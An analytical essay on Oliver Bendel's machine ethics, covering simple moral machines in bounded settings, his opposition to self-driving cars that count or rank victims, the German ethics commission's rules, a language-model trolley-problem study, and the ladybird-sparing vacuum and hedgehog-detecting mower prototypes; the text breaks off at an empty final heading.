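# Oliver Bendel's view that moral machines belong in closed, manageable environments

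## What Bendel means by a moral machine, and how the argument began

Oliver Bendel holds that people can build machines that follow moral rules, and have good reason to, when the machines work in small, bounded settings such as a home, a garden or a chat window. A machine there encounters few kinds of things and has few options, so its makers can write rules in advance that fit most situations. He opposes machines that choose between human lives, above all self-driving cars that would count or rank the people they might hit.

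Bendel is a philosopher and information scientist at the FHNW School of Business, part of a university of applied sciences in north-western Switzerland. He wrote his doctoral thesis on human-like software agents. He has worked on moral machines since 2012 and has built several prototypes with his students.

Machine ethics studies and builds machines whose decisions follow moral rules. In an essay in *APuZ 6–8/2018 kurz gefasst*, a magazine issue on artificial intelligence from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), Bendel contrasts the field with older branches of ethics, such as business ethics, which reflect on their subject but don't make anything. He cares more about getting justified moral rules to work in a machine than about the field's role in justifying them.

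### "Machine morality" as a technical term

Bendel uses "machine morality" much as computer scientists use "artificial intelligence". Just as AI researchers simulate human intelligence, machine ethicists simulate human morality, though so far only some of its basic features. In Teachtoday's interview *The moral of the machine*, he said that machines have no consciousness, will or empathy.

Bendel claims only that a machine can register its options very fast and then pick one, either by a preset moral rule or by estimating consequences. In the bpb essay, he places an advanced robot somewhere between animals and people in this one respect, since a dog cannot compare courses of action from a moral point of view. He calls neither the dog nor the robot good or evil, because that would require a good or evil will. Most existing moral machines remind him of human fundamentalists, who stubbornly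 follow the rules drummed into them.

Bendel hedged for some time on whether machines can bear responsibility. In 2018 he thought a machine might bear a "primary responsibility", in the thin sense that somebody has entrusted it with a task, though he could not see how anyone would call it to account. In a note to *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* (2019), his chapter in the *Handbuch Maschinenethik*, which he also edited, he doubted whether even that description was right. He no longer hedges in *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel*, a recent page on his website, where he describes a "proxy machine with proxy morality" that carries out rules humans have defined and has neither consciousness nor responsibility. "It's always humans that bear the responsibility," he told the interviewer in ti&m's *Digital ethics*, and the open question for him is which humans.

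### Simple and complex moral machines

Bendel's argument depends mainly on a distinction between simple and complex moral machines, which he makes in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016). A simple moral machine is a partly or fully autonomous system that follows a few simple rules in the standard situations its makers had in mind, or that decides correctly from observation and stored cases. A complex moral machine has to master a large number of morally charged situations. His examples are a self-driving car in an accident with people and a military drone ordered to kill people. He adds that humans tend to fail in such situations too. He offers the two terms for orientation and declines to draw a sharp line between them.

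Bendel's list of simple moral machines includes a chatbot that gives a suicidal user the right emergency number, a vacuum cleaner that spares small animals, a wind turbine that shuts down for birds and a 3D printer that will not make pistol parts. He also deliberately includes the self-driving car, which he gave as an example of a complex machine a few lines earlier. However complicated the vehicle, its moral task is simple if it brakes for every person, regardless of who they are, and varies its braking only for different kinds of animals. It does not have to weigh thousands of alternatives or put a value on anyone. "Simple" here describes the moral task, which designers keep simple largely by leaving things out.

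In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) calls it widely accepted that simple moral machines can make "proper or adequate decisions in not very complex situations". He cites only his own article from December 2013 for this, so it is better read as his claim than as a consensus. Still, his design method gives the claim some support. He draws the machine's choices as an annotated decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no checks with the moral, economic or safety reasons noted beside them. The available sensors must be able to give an unambiguous result for every check, and every branch must end in something the machine can do. He puts the workable size at ten to twenty checks.

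Those requirements show why a sparse setting helps. With few types of object, sensing is easier. Telling a beetle from a breadcrumb is hard, but easier than guessing what a cyclist is about to do. With few options, the designer has few endpoints to justify in the chart, and if events are foreseeable, the designer can draw the branches in advance. Some arithmetic (not Bendel's) makes the same point. Twenty independent yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways, so a chart of twenty checks is manageable only if most branches end early. They do for a vacuum cleaner, because usually nothing is in the way and the first check is enough. On a busy street many features matter at once, so fewer branches can end early.

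Bendel raises a further difficulty in another note to the handbook chapter. He writes that we leave the machine alone, and that it gets into situations that we may have foreseen but that turn out differently. The morality stays the same, but its context and relevance change. Bendel doesn't conclude anything in the note about where machines belong, but I would guess that this difficulty is the best reason to prefer bounded places. A rule can misfire whenever something unexpected happens, and that happens less often on a living-room floor than at a road junction. A bounded place still doesn't guarantee that the rules will work, because a robot vacuum in an empty flat is exactly the kind of machine that we leave alone.

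### Where the machine works, and what it can get wrong

*Towards animal-friendly machines* (Bendel, 2018) sorts the places where machines operate into "closed, semi-closed and open environments". Bendel had used a similar scale, with "half-open" in the middle, in *Service Robots in Public Spaces*, an article for the German online magazine Telepolis. Vacuum, mowing and pool robots work in closed or half-open spaces. Pavements, squares and other shared spaces are half-open or open, and he writes that "accidents and misunderstandings are inevitable" there. He offers no test for telling these grades apart. He concedes that homes and gardens are not really closed in the way a computer game is, because people and chance events keep interfering. His papers treat even a lawn as a relatively complex environment, and a meadow as a more complex one.

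Bendel comes closest to the phrase "closed, manageable environments" at the end of the bpb essay, where he writes that animal-friendly vacuum robots move in "geschlossenen oder halboffenen Welten" (closed or half-open worlds) and make simple decisions. But his word for "manageable", *überschaubar*, describes situations, not places, and he applies it to open worlds. For example, a manageable situation can arise on an ordinary road if the car's moral choices concern only animals. Bendel had already remarked in 2016 that moral machines usually move in open worlds, which "have to be closed partly"; either a wall or a narrower task can do this.

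The view combines two variables, the complexity of the setting and the size of the stakes, which often but not necessarily rise together. The ratings in this table are the author's own, not Bendel's.

| Setting and machine | Complexity of the setting | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Living room, robot vacuum | Low: flat floor, few kinds of object | Small: an insect, perhaps an earring |
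| Lawn, robot mower | Moderate: plants, wildlife, weather | Moderate: injured animals |
| Chat window, chatbot | Low in space, high in language: users can type anything | Usually nothing, but possibly a life if the user is suicidal |
| Motorway, self-driving car | Moderate: no pedestrians or cyclists | Very high: human lives at speed |
| City street, self-driving car | High: people on foot, on bicycles and in cars | Very high: human lives |

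The living room and the city street are at opposite ends in both complexity and stakes, so Bendel's view can look like a single idea. The motorway shows that the two concerns are separate. Bendel would let self-driving cars onto motorways but keep them out of cities, because cities are more complex. He opposes machines that weigh human lives because of the stakes, and that objection applies on the motorway as well. Bendel's *Der Roboter im Roboter* (2016) would allow complex moral machines with power over life and death only in extreme cases, such as a threat from "an evil power". The chat window is harder to classify, because the machine cannot leave it but users can raise almost any subject.

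### From four machine types to braking for animals

The earliest dated article by Bendel listed in his *Einleitung* (2019), the introduction to the handbook, is "Die Moral der Maschinen" ("The morality of machines"), published by the Swiss news site inside-it.ch on 24 October 2012. Bendel later recalled deciding that year to concentrate on four types of machine: self-driving cars, civilian drones, care and therapy robots, and chatbots, which were then rather out of fashion. Cars and drones move in the open world, so he evidently did not yet prefer bounded settings. His early work included a thought experiment about a self-driving car, for which a student wrote a formula that ranked and counted potential victims.

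In *Über gute und böse Maschinen* (2013), an article for the Swiss trade magazine *ict*, Bendel applied the main ethical theories to machines. Duty ethics seemed to suit rule-based systems. One could give a drone a rule to kill every terrorist and a stronger rule to kill no civilian, and it would turn away when its target stepped into a crowd. He asked whether people would still find that sensible if the same man flew a plane into a nuclear power station a week later. Calculating consequences also seemed promising, though he was unsure that those affected would always accept the result. He also doubted that a machine which learned virtues from models would always act well. He ended by advising people not to give machines their morality unnecessarily, since some machines urgently need it and others do not deserve it. That already divides machines into two groups, but the article does not grade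 environments or define a category of simple moral machines.

The category followed later that year, while the grading appears only in later articles, such as the one on service robots in public spaces. On 20 November 2013 Bendel published an article on machine dilemmas, "Buridans Robot", and two weeks later "Ich bremse auch für Tiere" ("I brake for animals too"), subtitled "reflections on simple moral machines". His later papers cite the second article for the idea of the simple moral machine and for the claim about not very complex situations. *Considerations about the relationship between animal and machine ethics* (Bendel, 2013), a journal article he had submitted in June, appeared within days. In it he observed that machine ethicists had concerned themselves almost exclusively with machines and humans. He described service robots that move about "in a certain area, for instance in gardens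 or in apartments", and proposed designs ranging from vacuum robots that spare spiders to very complex machines. His university, FHNW, presented the article as one of the first to connect animal ethics with machine ethics (*Zur Verbindung von Tier- und Maschinenethik*, 2013). The turn to animals probably mattered more to the later argument than any definition, because it gave him a real moral question on which a wrong answer would do much less harm.

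### The objection that machines cannot be moral

Some philosophers reject machine ethics altogether. Karsten Weber, who heads a technology-assessment laboratory in Regensburg, contributed a chapter to Rath, Krotz and Karmasin's *Maschinenethik* (2019). The chapter's title refers to the "Sinnlosigkeit" (pointlessness) of machine ethics, in concept and in content, and describes autonomy and morality as ascriptions, qualities that people attribute to something. On that view, a vacuum cleaner that stops for a ladybird has no morality, and people only describe it as moral. *Why machines cannot be moral* argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person who makes it, so engineers could produce at best "a shallow simulacrum of ethics", of limited use in confronting the dilemmas that AI creates.

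In an interview with the film-education site kinofenster.de, *Machine morality reflects certain aspects of human morality*, Bendel called the debate over whether machines are truly intelligent or truly moral "utterly superfluous". He said these words are metaphors that have become technical terms, and that "autonomy" likewise has its own meaning in engineering. The bpb essay gives the example of robots that play football. In a certain sense there are no such robots, but anyone who insists on that will find it hard to talk about robots at all.

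This reply answers the complaint about vocabulary, though Bendel has not always kept to it. In 2016 he suggested that machine morality might be a goal as well as a metaphor, and that machines could one day have a morality worthy of the name. The reply does not answer the charge of limited usefulness, but the bounded setting helps to answer it. A shallow imitation of morality may be enough for sparing beetles, though that does not mean it would be enough for choosing between people.

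Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher then at Stuttgart, gives a more nuanced account in the same bpb issue. She treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has basic agency if it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to them and starts activities without direct human intervention, and if it has internal states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions. If one of those states represents a moral value, such as a patient's autonomy, and the system acts on it, then the system acts morally in a rudimentary sense. Misselhorn does not hold it morally responsible, because it lacks consciousness and free will and cannot reflect on its values or justify them.

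On this view, machines can be moral in more than a metaphorical sense, but Bendel's simplest designs may not meet its standard. In an annotated decision tree, the moral reasons are in notes for developers, and the machine only runs the checks. Misselhorn and Bendel are closer on where such machines cause the least trouble. She points out that a care system at home can adapt to its user's values and that nobody need be forced to have one, whereas people in traffic cannot avoid other people's cars, so the rules there must bind everyone. Bendel likewise argues that in many situations in the house and garden only the residents' own morality counts, and that a machine can be built for them without waiting for a global ethics.

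## Why he rejects cars that decide whom to kill

Bendel's opposition to cars that choose their victims goes back to a formula that would let them do it. Matthias Schnyder, one of his students, wrote it in a term paper, for a car that can no longer avoid an accident. *Towards Machine Ethics*, which Bendel wrote for a 2013 conference in Prague with contributions by Gwendolin Wilke, describes it in words. The car estimates the harm that each possible manoeuvre would do to humans, animals and things, gives each kind of harm its own weight and adds up the results. In symbols, the damage from a manoeuvre *m* is

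D(m) = w₁ × harm to humans + w₂ × harm to animals + w₃ × harm to things

and the car carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

The paper gives no weights, so suppose that an injured person counts 100, an injured animal 5 and a damaged object 1. If the car stays in its lane, it will hit two pedestrians, for a total of 200. If it swerves, it will hit a cyclist and a parked car, for a total of 101. Under the formula, the car swerves because that total is lower. But suppose the weight also depends on who the person is, with 40 for a pensioner and 100 for anyone else. If both pedestrians are pensioners, staying in the lane totals only 80, so the car hits them instead of the cyclist.

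Bendel calls counting victims "quantifying", and ranking them by age, gender, ethnicity or importance "qualifying". *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (Hatemo, Weickhardt et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, reports his conclusion that a car should neither quantify nor qualify humans. He told ti&m that a formula from 2012 could do both, and that it came with his advice not to use it.

His texts from 2013 are milder than that. In ict he only doubted that the people affected would always accept the result. In the Prague paper he mentioned weights for humans, animals and things but no ranking among people, and he did not warn against the formula. He ended it "sceptical" that anyone could satisfactorily build a complex moral code into a machine, which is a doubt about feasibility. By 2016 he was objecting on moral grounds as well.

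### What he said in 2016

Bendel appeared in three German publications within about two weeks. Sarah Straumann quoted all three on one of his university's blogs, in posts including *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse* (2016) ("Human lives are not a quantity to calculate with").

*Der Spiegel* of 27 February reported that he distrusted the car industry's optimistic visions and thought it "fatal" to leave complex moral decisions to machines. On 12 March he told the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* that he had nothing against self-driving cars as such, but didn't think the car was a suitable place to put machine ethics into practice, at least where lives were concerned. He found it "difficult and hardly acceptable" for machines to decide about human lives.

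A day later, in *Der Sonntag*, he said he wanted hybrid cars in which people could still intervene, and he called Google's plan to remove the steering wheel and pedals a mistake that "makes us powerless". He would allow self-driving cars between cities, on straight stretches such as motorways, but ban them from city traffic "at the moment" because "cities are too complicated".

Bendel explains his position most fully in an essay on self-driving cars that he wrote for the magazine *swissfuture* later that year. He responds to the objection that a car in trouble will simply brake by saying that brakes seldom fail, but full braking very often comes too late. A human driver then swerves in desperation or spots a way out. A machine can compare the alternatives and choose one rationally, which "sounds wonderful", but he does not want cars to decide about life and death by comparing and weighing.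 He also rejects leaving the choice to a random generator. Frank Rinderknecht, head of the Swiss concept-car firm Rinspeed, had suggested an "intuitive machine" to him, and Bendel says only that one can think about it.

### Complexity and ranking are separate objections

The phrase "at the moment" in *Der Sonntag* ties the city ban to the state of the technology. The Prague paper helps to explain what is too complicated. In it, Bendel and Wilke contrast an accident in the desert involving two people with one in a town involving several people and machines. They also point out that many rule-based systems treat anything they have no information about as false. That works in a computer game, where the program has the complete state of the world. On a street, a car built that way would treat the space behind a parked van as empty because it had not detected a child there. A car that calculates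 consequences must also predict what everyone nearby will do next. Better sensors and better prediction would weaken all of these objections, and at some point the ban would no longer be justified.

Such progress would not remove Bendel's objection to ranking people, because a car that could reliably tell a pensioner from a schoolgirl would be better equipped to do what he opposes. He told *Der Sonntag* that a crash may pose no moral question for a human driver, because everything happens too fast, but that a machine has time to evaluate its options. So the moral problem arises from the machine's speed.

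The *swissfuture* essay connects the two objections. Bendel expects that cars in cities would often have to "decide" whom to run over, and he wants self-driving cars used where accidents are unlikely. Keeping them on motorways would therefore also reduce how often they face that choice. They will still face it sometimes, and then his position leaves little except a fixed rule such as braking in the lane, which he says often fails.

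Bendel says little about why ranking people is wrong. He writes that the road is no battlefield and that machines that let the girl live and kill the pensioner have no business there. Many people share that conviction, but it isn't much of an argument, and it applies better to ranking people than to counting them.

### Braking for the last frog

In the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* interview, Bendel wondered whether one could build a car that brakes for the last frog of its species, "of course only if nobody is driving behind". He later told ti&m that cars could brake hard or swerve for small animals such as tortoises and hedgehogs, as well as for large ones, if this endangered no road user. Hatemo and colleagues add that a group of animals or a rare species may require an emergency stop.

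Bendel modelled an animal-friendly car in his 2016 paper on annotated decision trees. The following chain of checks is a rough reconstruction, not his own chart, and puts in order the conditions he has named elsewhere.

1. Is a living being in the car's path? If not, drive on.
2. Could it be a person? If so, brake as hard as possible, whoever it is.
3. If it is an animal, would hard braking or swerving endanger anyone on the road? If so, do neither.
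4. Is the animal one that the designers have marked for an emergency stop, because it is rare, for example, or part of a group? If so, stop.
5. Otherwise, slow down as far as traffic allows.

Bendel accepts that this car makes moral decisions on open roads, so the environment alone does not rule out a moral machine. The fourth check counts lives when it favours groups and ranks them when it favours rare species. He accepts both for frogs but rejects them for people, so his criterion is whether the machine weighs human lives.

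The third check, "no road user is endangered", is harder to make than "nobody is driving behind", which a rear sensor can confirm. It requires an estimate of risk, and hard braking nearly always carries a little risk, if only to the passengers. Read strictly, the condition would rule out almost every emergency stop for a hedgehog. A looser reading requires somebody to decide how much human risk a hedgehog is worth, which again involves weighing human lives, though on a small scale. The frog version avoids this problem but saves fewer frogs.

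### The German ethics commission

Alexander Dobrindt, then Germany's transport minister, set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the commission, whose 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The ministry published their 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Bendel told ti&m that the commission "came to the same conclusion" as he had about the formula.

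| Question | Bendel | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| May a car rank people by age, gender and so on? | No | No |
| May it count victims? | No | It may not offset victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable |
| May it protect animals? | Yes, if no road user is endangered | People come first: it must accept harm to animals if that prevents injury to people |
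| May it drive in cities? | Not "at the moment" (2016) | No ban by location; any licence requires less harm than human driving causes |

He is right about ranking. The commission forbids any distinction by personal features in an unavoidable accident, and the variant of the formula with a discount for pensioners would break that rule. German lawyers already held a similar view. In a press report that Straumann collected, Klaus Schartel of Daimler's legal department said that German law did not allow anyone to program a decision for one person and against another.

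Bendel and the commission agree only partly on counting victims. The commission's ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. One way to reconcile the two is to say that designers may choose, before anyone knows who the victims will be, a general rule that will hurt fewer people, but the car may not weigh two identified pedestrians against an identified cyclist. Bendel makes no allowance for such general rules. The commission adds that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which would protect somebody on the pavement even if hitting them would save more people.

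The commission also gives reasoning that Bendel mostly leaves out. It explains in its eighth rule that a real dilemma depends on the particular situation and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. A court can take the circumstances into account afterwards, but a programmer has to write the rule before knowing them.

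Catrin Misselhorn, now a professor in Göttingen, makes a related argument in *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026), an October interview in the Argentine newspaper Perfil. She accepts moral machines in some areas but not in others. A parent in an emergency may save their own child, she says, but nobody could program that as a general rule, because other people's children have the same rights. If machines are to decide about life and death, the state would have to set the principles, because protecting citizens is its duty and not a private company's. But the state could not adopt a principle of sacrificing innocent people to save a larger number, because that would violate the same duty.

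Her argument is a better reason for refusing to count lives than the ones Bendel himself gives. It doesn't depend on how good the sensors are, and it would apply on an empty motorway as much as in a city. But when every available manoeuvre will kill somebody innocent, a ban on sacrificing the innocent cannot settle what the car should do unless hitting the person already in its path does not count as a sacrifice.

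### Any crash rule is a choice

That gap invites a serious objection. In *Unfallalgorithmen*, a philosophical study of crash algorithms, Schäffner (2024) says that accident dilemmas are insoluble and that people can only decide them. If designers tell a car to brake in its lane and never swerve, they have decided that whoever is in the lane will bear the harm. In the example above, a car following that rule hits two pedestrians, where another rule would have had it hit one cyclist. The designers made that choice months before the crash, even though they declined to count the victims.

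A supporter of Bendel can reply that such a rule at least uses no information about the victims and treats nobody as worth less than anybody else. This seems a good defence of the ban on ranking, because a car doesn't need anyone's age to brake. It is a weaker defence of the ban on counting. Suppose the three people in the example don't know which of them will be the cyclist, and each is equally likely to be. Each has a two-in-three chance of being hit under "stay in the lane", but a one-in-three chance under "hit fewer people", so all three have reason to prefer the counting rule. The argument weakens when people do know which position they will be in, since a counting rule shifts danger onto those who usually travel alone, such as cyclists, but it still shows that refusing to count also harms people.

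The city ban faces a similar objection on a larger scale. If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, keeping them out leads to avoidable deaths, and dilemmas over whom to hit would be a tiny part of the total harm. The commission wrote that introducing automated driving may be ethically "mandated" if it can limit damage. Its fifth rule comes close to Bendel's approach by listing "controllable traffic environments" as a way to prevent dilemmas, but only as one of several.

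When Bendel proposed the ban, whether driverless cars would be safer than human drivers was largely a matter of prediction. Companies have since put driverless taxis on ordinary streets in several American cities, so researchers can now use crash records to check. They should compare driving on similar streets, in similar weather and at similar times of day. Deaths are too rare to settle the question quickly. If human drivers in some city kill ten people per billion kilometres, an equally dangerous driverless fleet would still have about a 37 per cent chance of covering its first 100 million kilometres without a death. Injuries are more frequent, so comparing injury rates would give an answer sooner.

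A good enough record would remove the main reason for the ban, since Bendel based it on what cities were like for the cars of 2016. In the ti&m interview, some years later, he neither repeated nor withdrew the ban. He said more generally that people shouldn't use autonomous systems at all in some contexts, this time because it would make responsibility much simpler to assign. That is true, but it isn't a good enough reason to accept avoidable deaths. The commission preferred to move liability from drivers to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that make infrastructure and policy decisions.

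### Language models at the switch

In 2025 Bendel returned to the subject with three FHNW computer science students. *An LLM Decides the Trolley Problem* describes an earlier, small study in which Sahan Hatemo put the trolley problem to the language model Llama-2-13B-chat, using eight personas of different nationality or ethnicity. The larger study by Hatemo and colleagues used three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters each: LLaMA-3.1, Mistral's Ministral and Qwen2.5.

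The team used three scenarios. In the *switch* case, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In the *loop* case, the side track leads back to the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person there. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The prompts told the model to answer as a person of a given age, nationality and gender, "with all the typical stereotypes". Seventy-one ages, six nationalities and two genders made 852 personas. Native speakers translated the prompts into the six languages. Another language model, with human checks, classified each answer as intervening or not.

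The team compared the models' answers with those from the Moral Machine project, a worldwide online survey in which about 68,000 people responded to each scenario. Across all three scenarios, between 67 and 74 per cent of the people in the six countries chose to sacrifice one person for five. Mistral intervened more often than people did for every nationality except French, LLaMA was usually closer to the human rate, and Qwen generally intervened less. Some gaps were much larger than the averages. The rates below, in per cent, are the human figures plus the reported differences.

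| Persona and scenario | People | Mistral | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, switch | 90.5 | 63.5 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
| French, footbridge | 46.3 | 28.7 | 81.4 | 17.1 |
| German, switch | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| German, footbridge | 46.0 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 66.9 |
| Brazilian, switch | 84.3 | 90.7 | 96.5 | 21.3 |
| Brazilian, footbridge | 53.8 | 91.2 | 50.0 | 28.3 |

Qwen with a German persona is the most instructive case, because a check on averages alone would have missed its errors. Its average over the three scenarios was within 0.6 points of the German respondents', one of the closest matches in the study. But it chose to pull the lever much less often than they did and to push the man much more often, and these errors cancelled out. It chose to push a man off a bridge slightly more often than to pull a lever, the reverse of the pattern among people in all six countries.

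The numbers don't show that the models hold national prejudices of their own. The prompts asked for stereotypes, and the language changed along with the nationality, so the French wording may partly explain the French result. The human sample was also young and more than two-thirds male. Wording can strongly affect the results of such tests. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, re-examined an earlier finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely favoured sacrificing one person to save five. The phrase "Should I…?" had triggered safety refusals, which caused the low rate. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, 99 per cent of the answers were in favour.

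The study also differs from the crash formula in that it gave a nationality to the persona making the decision and left the people on the tracks anonymous, so the results cannot show whether a model would rank victims. Qwen pulled the lever in 80 per cent of cases when it answered as an American and in 20 per cent when it answered as a French person, although the decider's nationality has no bearing on the dilemma. Hatemo and colleagues conclude that developers should refine language models to make them fairer. Bendel's own position would call for the simpler step of never letting a model in a car decide whom to kill.

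## The vacuum cleaner and the lawnmower

Bendel often uses LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds, to explain what a simple moral machine is. In 2014 he published a design study, a rough description of the robot's look and functions, and a year later he drew an annotated decision tree for the robot. In January 2017 his university advertised a project in which students, under his supervision, would choose or develop the sensors, improve the tree and build a prototype.

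The students seem to have built a prototype. According to *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG*, a post on Bendel's website, he had devised 13 moral or immoral machines since 2012, and his teams had built nine of them, including LADYBIRD. A press release, *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), also lists it among the university's prototypes, but the same list includes a self-driving car, which a business school is unlikely to have built. Neither text gives test results, so it is unclear how well the prototype could tell a ladybird from a crumb. Bendel wrote in 2017, before the students had built anything, that his modelling had shown such a machine to be possible "without further ado", but that modelling was a chart and could not show whether the sensors would work.

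### Recognising a ladybird

Bendel proposes three methods. A colour sensor looks for red, reddish or yellowish objects. Pattern recognition measures the size and spacing of the dots on the wings. Image recognition then classifies the whole animal, as some phone apps could already do. He wants the robot to combine the three because a piece of pizza, which it should normally remove, can also be red with dots.

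Suppose, for illustration, that each method recognises 90 per cent of ladybirds, wrongly accepts 10 per cent of other objects, and errs independently of the other two. If the robot stops only when all three agree, it stops needlessly for one other object in a thousand but misses 27 per cent of ladybirds. If one positive result is enough, it misses one ladybird in a thousand but stops for 27 per cent of other objects. Real errors would overlap more. The pizza, for example, can produce a false positive from both the colour sensor and the pattern check, so if all three must agree, only the third method can prevent a needless stop.

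A designer who cares about ladybirds can accept many needless stops, because each one leaves behind only a patch of dust. This is an advantage of the living room over the road, where a needless emergency stop can injure somebody.

### The decision tree and four test cases

The tree starts from the robot's main activity, suction, and Bendel describes three checks.

1. Is something in the robot's path? If not, it carries on.
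2. Is it an animal? If not, other factors come in. A robot that can classify what it is about to suck in could also spare jewellery and coins.
3. How big is the animal? A cat is too big for the suction equipment, so there is no problem. A ladybird is small enough, so the robot stops and, if necessary, alerts anyone who is at home.

Numbered notes at each branch give the reasons. At the second check, a moral note might read "do not kill harmless animals needlessly", an economic note "customers will pay more for a robot that spares earrings", and a safety note "hard objects can damage the fan". (These examples are not Bendel's.) The notes help developers justify their choices, and Bendel suggests manufacturers could also print them in the manual. He calls his own moral assumptions "crude and simple" and doesn't need a majority to share them, since he only wants to demonstrate the principle.

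| Object | What marks it out | What LADYBIRD should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | Red or yellowish, dotted, beetle-shaped, small | Stop |
| Cat | Too big to suck in | Carry on without bothering it |
| Spider | An animal, and small | Suck it in, if the owner wants that |
| Red slice of pizza | Red, perhaps dotted, wrong overall shape | Suck it in, unless it is too big |

In 2013 Bendel proposed vacuum robots that spare spiders, but LADYBIRD makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies because some people fetch the vacuum cleaner to get rid of them. He admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. The exception also requires a check for species in addition to the three checks above, because a spider can be as small as a ladybird.

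The designer then has to choose a default. If the robot spares only what it recognises as a ladybird, it will kill any ladybird it fails to recognise. If it spares every small animal except those it recognises as spiders, woodlice or flies, it will more often err by leaving a spider alive. Bendel also considers collecting ladybirds in a separate container, from which the owner could release them outdoors. The robot would not have to stop, but the suction might injure the insects.

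### Whose morality counts at home

Bendel's argument that household machines need no global ethics comes at the end of the 2017 paper and has five steps.

1. Critics say that moral machines need a global ethics and that attempts to build them are therefore bound to fail.
2. In the house and garden, however, there are many situations in which only the morality of the residents and owners counts.
3. In those situations the robot does what its owner would do, and the owner bought it for exactly that purpose.
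4. Manufacturers can offer different models, and customers can choose between them as they do with fair-trade and organic goods.
5. Machine ethics can therefore look for such situations and build machines for them.

The argument works as a reply to the critics because they make a claim about all moral machines, and one good counterexample refutes such a claim. How widely it applies depends on its middle steps, which hold only under certain conditions.

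The second step needs a private space, because a cleaning robot in a railway station moves among people who did not choose it and may not share its owner's views. The step also requires that nobody outside the household is harmed. If the neighbour's tortoise wanders onto the lawn, the owner's moral views are no longer the only ones that count, even though the mower is still in the garden.

The third step treats the owner's morality as a single thing, but members of a household can disagree. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* describes one team's design for a home robot that acts as an extension of the mother and performs only tasks she would accept herself. In a poll of 172 people reported in Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says*, about 43 per cent found this effective and roughly as many were undecided. A family can probably settle what to do about ladybirds in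 a short conversation. Bendel's later morality menu, a set of switches for an owner's moral preferences, would record the result more exactly, but somebody would still have to decide who sets the switches.

The comparison with fair trade in the fourth step helps Bendel less than it seems to. People buy fair-trade coffee for the sake of farmers, who are outside the home and whose interests do not depend on the customer's taste. The law also bans slave labour instead of leaving it to shoppers to object. So the comparison supports free choice only above some minimum that binds everyone.

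In *Making moral machines*, the Australian researchers Formosa and Ryan (2020), a philosopher and a computer scientist, answer the same critics differently. They argue that people agree on quite a lot, such as the wrongness of killing for fun, and that medicine and warfare have broadly accepted principles. Where people disagree, they still have to make decisions, and a machine could be in the same position. This reply does not depend on privacy, so it covers far more machines than Bendel's, including the cars he rejects.

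Bendel's narrower approach is easier to test. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) surveyed attempts to program ethics into machines and found no consensus on which theory suits any particular field. He also found no settled way to check whether an attempt has succeeded, so researchers often test their systems on dilemmas whose right answer is disputed. He suggests that a separate ethics for each field might be an intermediate step. LADYBIRD fits that suggestion, and it could be tested by putting a hundred ladybirds and a hundred crumbs on the floor and counting how many of each it vacuums up.

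### A hedgehog in the dark

Robot mowers do more serious damage. According to *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG*, commercial models repeatedly kill young hedgehogs in the dark. Bendel started a project on the problem, and four students worked on it from June 2019 to January 2020. Beugger, Chang and colleagues (2020) report in *Happy Hedgehog* that they could not access the code of existing mowers, so they imitated one with a "PiCar", a small programmable model car. They then chose sensors, adapted the car's code and trained a model to recognise hedgehogs.

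A lawn is a harder environment for a machine than a floor. The light changes, and at night there may be none. Grass and leaves can hide part of an animal, whereas a beetle on a parquet floor is easy to see. Wild animals come and go without the owner's knowledge, so nobody can clear the lawn of them in advance. A hedgehog in danger tends to roll up, which does not protect it from a blade.

The prototype detects hedgehogs in two stages. A thermal camera looks for warm objects. When it finds one, image recognition examines the object further, with a lamp on top of the vehicle to help at night. If image recognition identifies a hedgehog, the robot stops work. The first stage saves effort because most of a lawn is not warm. But if the thermal camera misses a hedgehog, perhaps because the ground is still warm after a hot day, the robot never runs image recognition on it.

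The published results are thin. After training with "hundreds of photos", the robot can identify a hedgehog "quite accurately", and *Another Animal-friendly Machine*, an earlier post on the same site, has the same wording. Neither post gives a detection rate or a number of false alarms. Beugger and colleagues write that the project "ensures appropriate actions", a strong claim to make without figures. Even a perfect score would need to come from many trials. If the robot stopped for all of 100 hedgehogs, its true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent, since a robot with that rate would complete 100 trials without a miss about one time in twenty.

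Bendel, Graf and Bollier presented the project at a symposium in 2021. The summary of their paper in *Abstracts*, a page on Bendel's website, mentions "obvious weaknesses and possible improvements" without naming them. One weakness is that the students, by their account, used a model car. It has no spinning blade, so stopping it in time does not show that a mower would stop in time. The rule is also a weakness, because a mower that stops only for hedgehogs could injure a cat or a toddler's foot even though its thermal camera has detected something warm. Stopping for every warm object would protect more animals and would not need image recognition, but it would interrupt the mowing more often.

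### Ethics or a safety feature?

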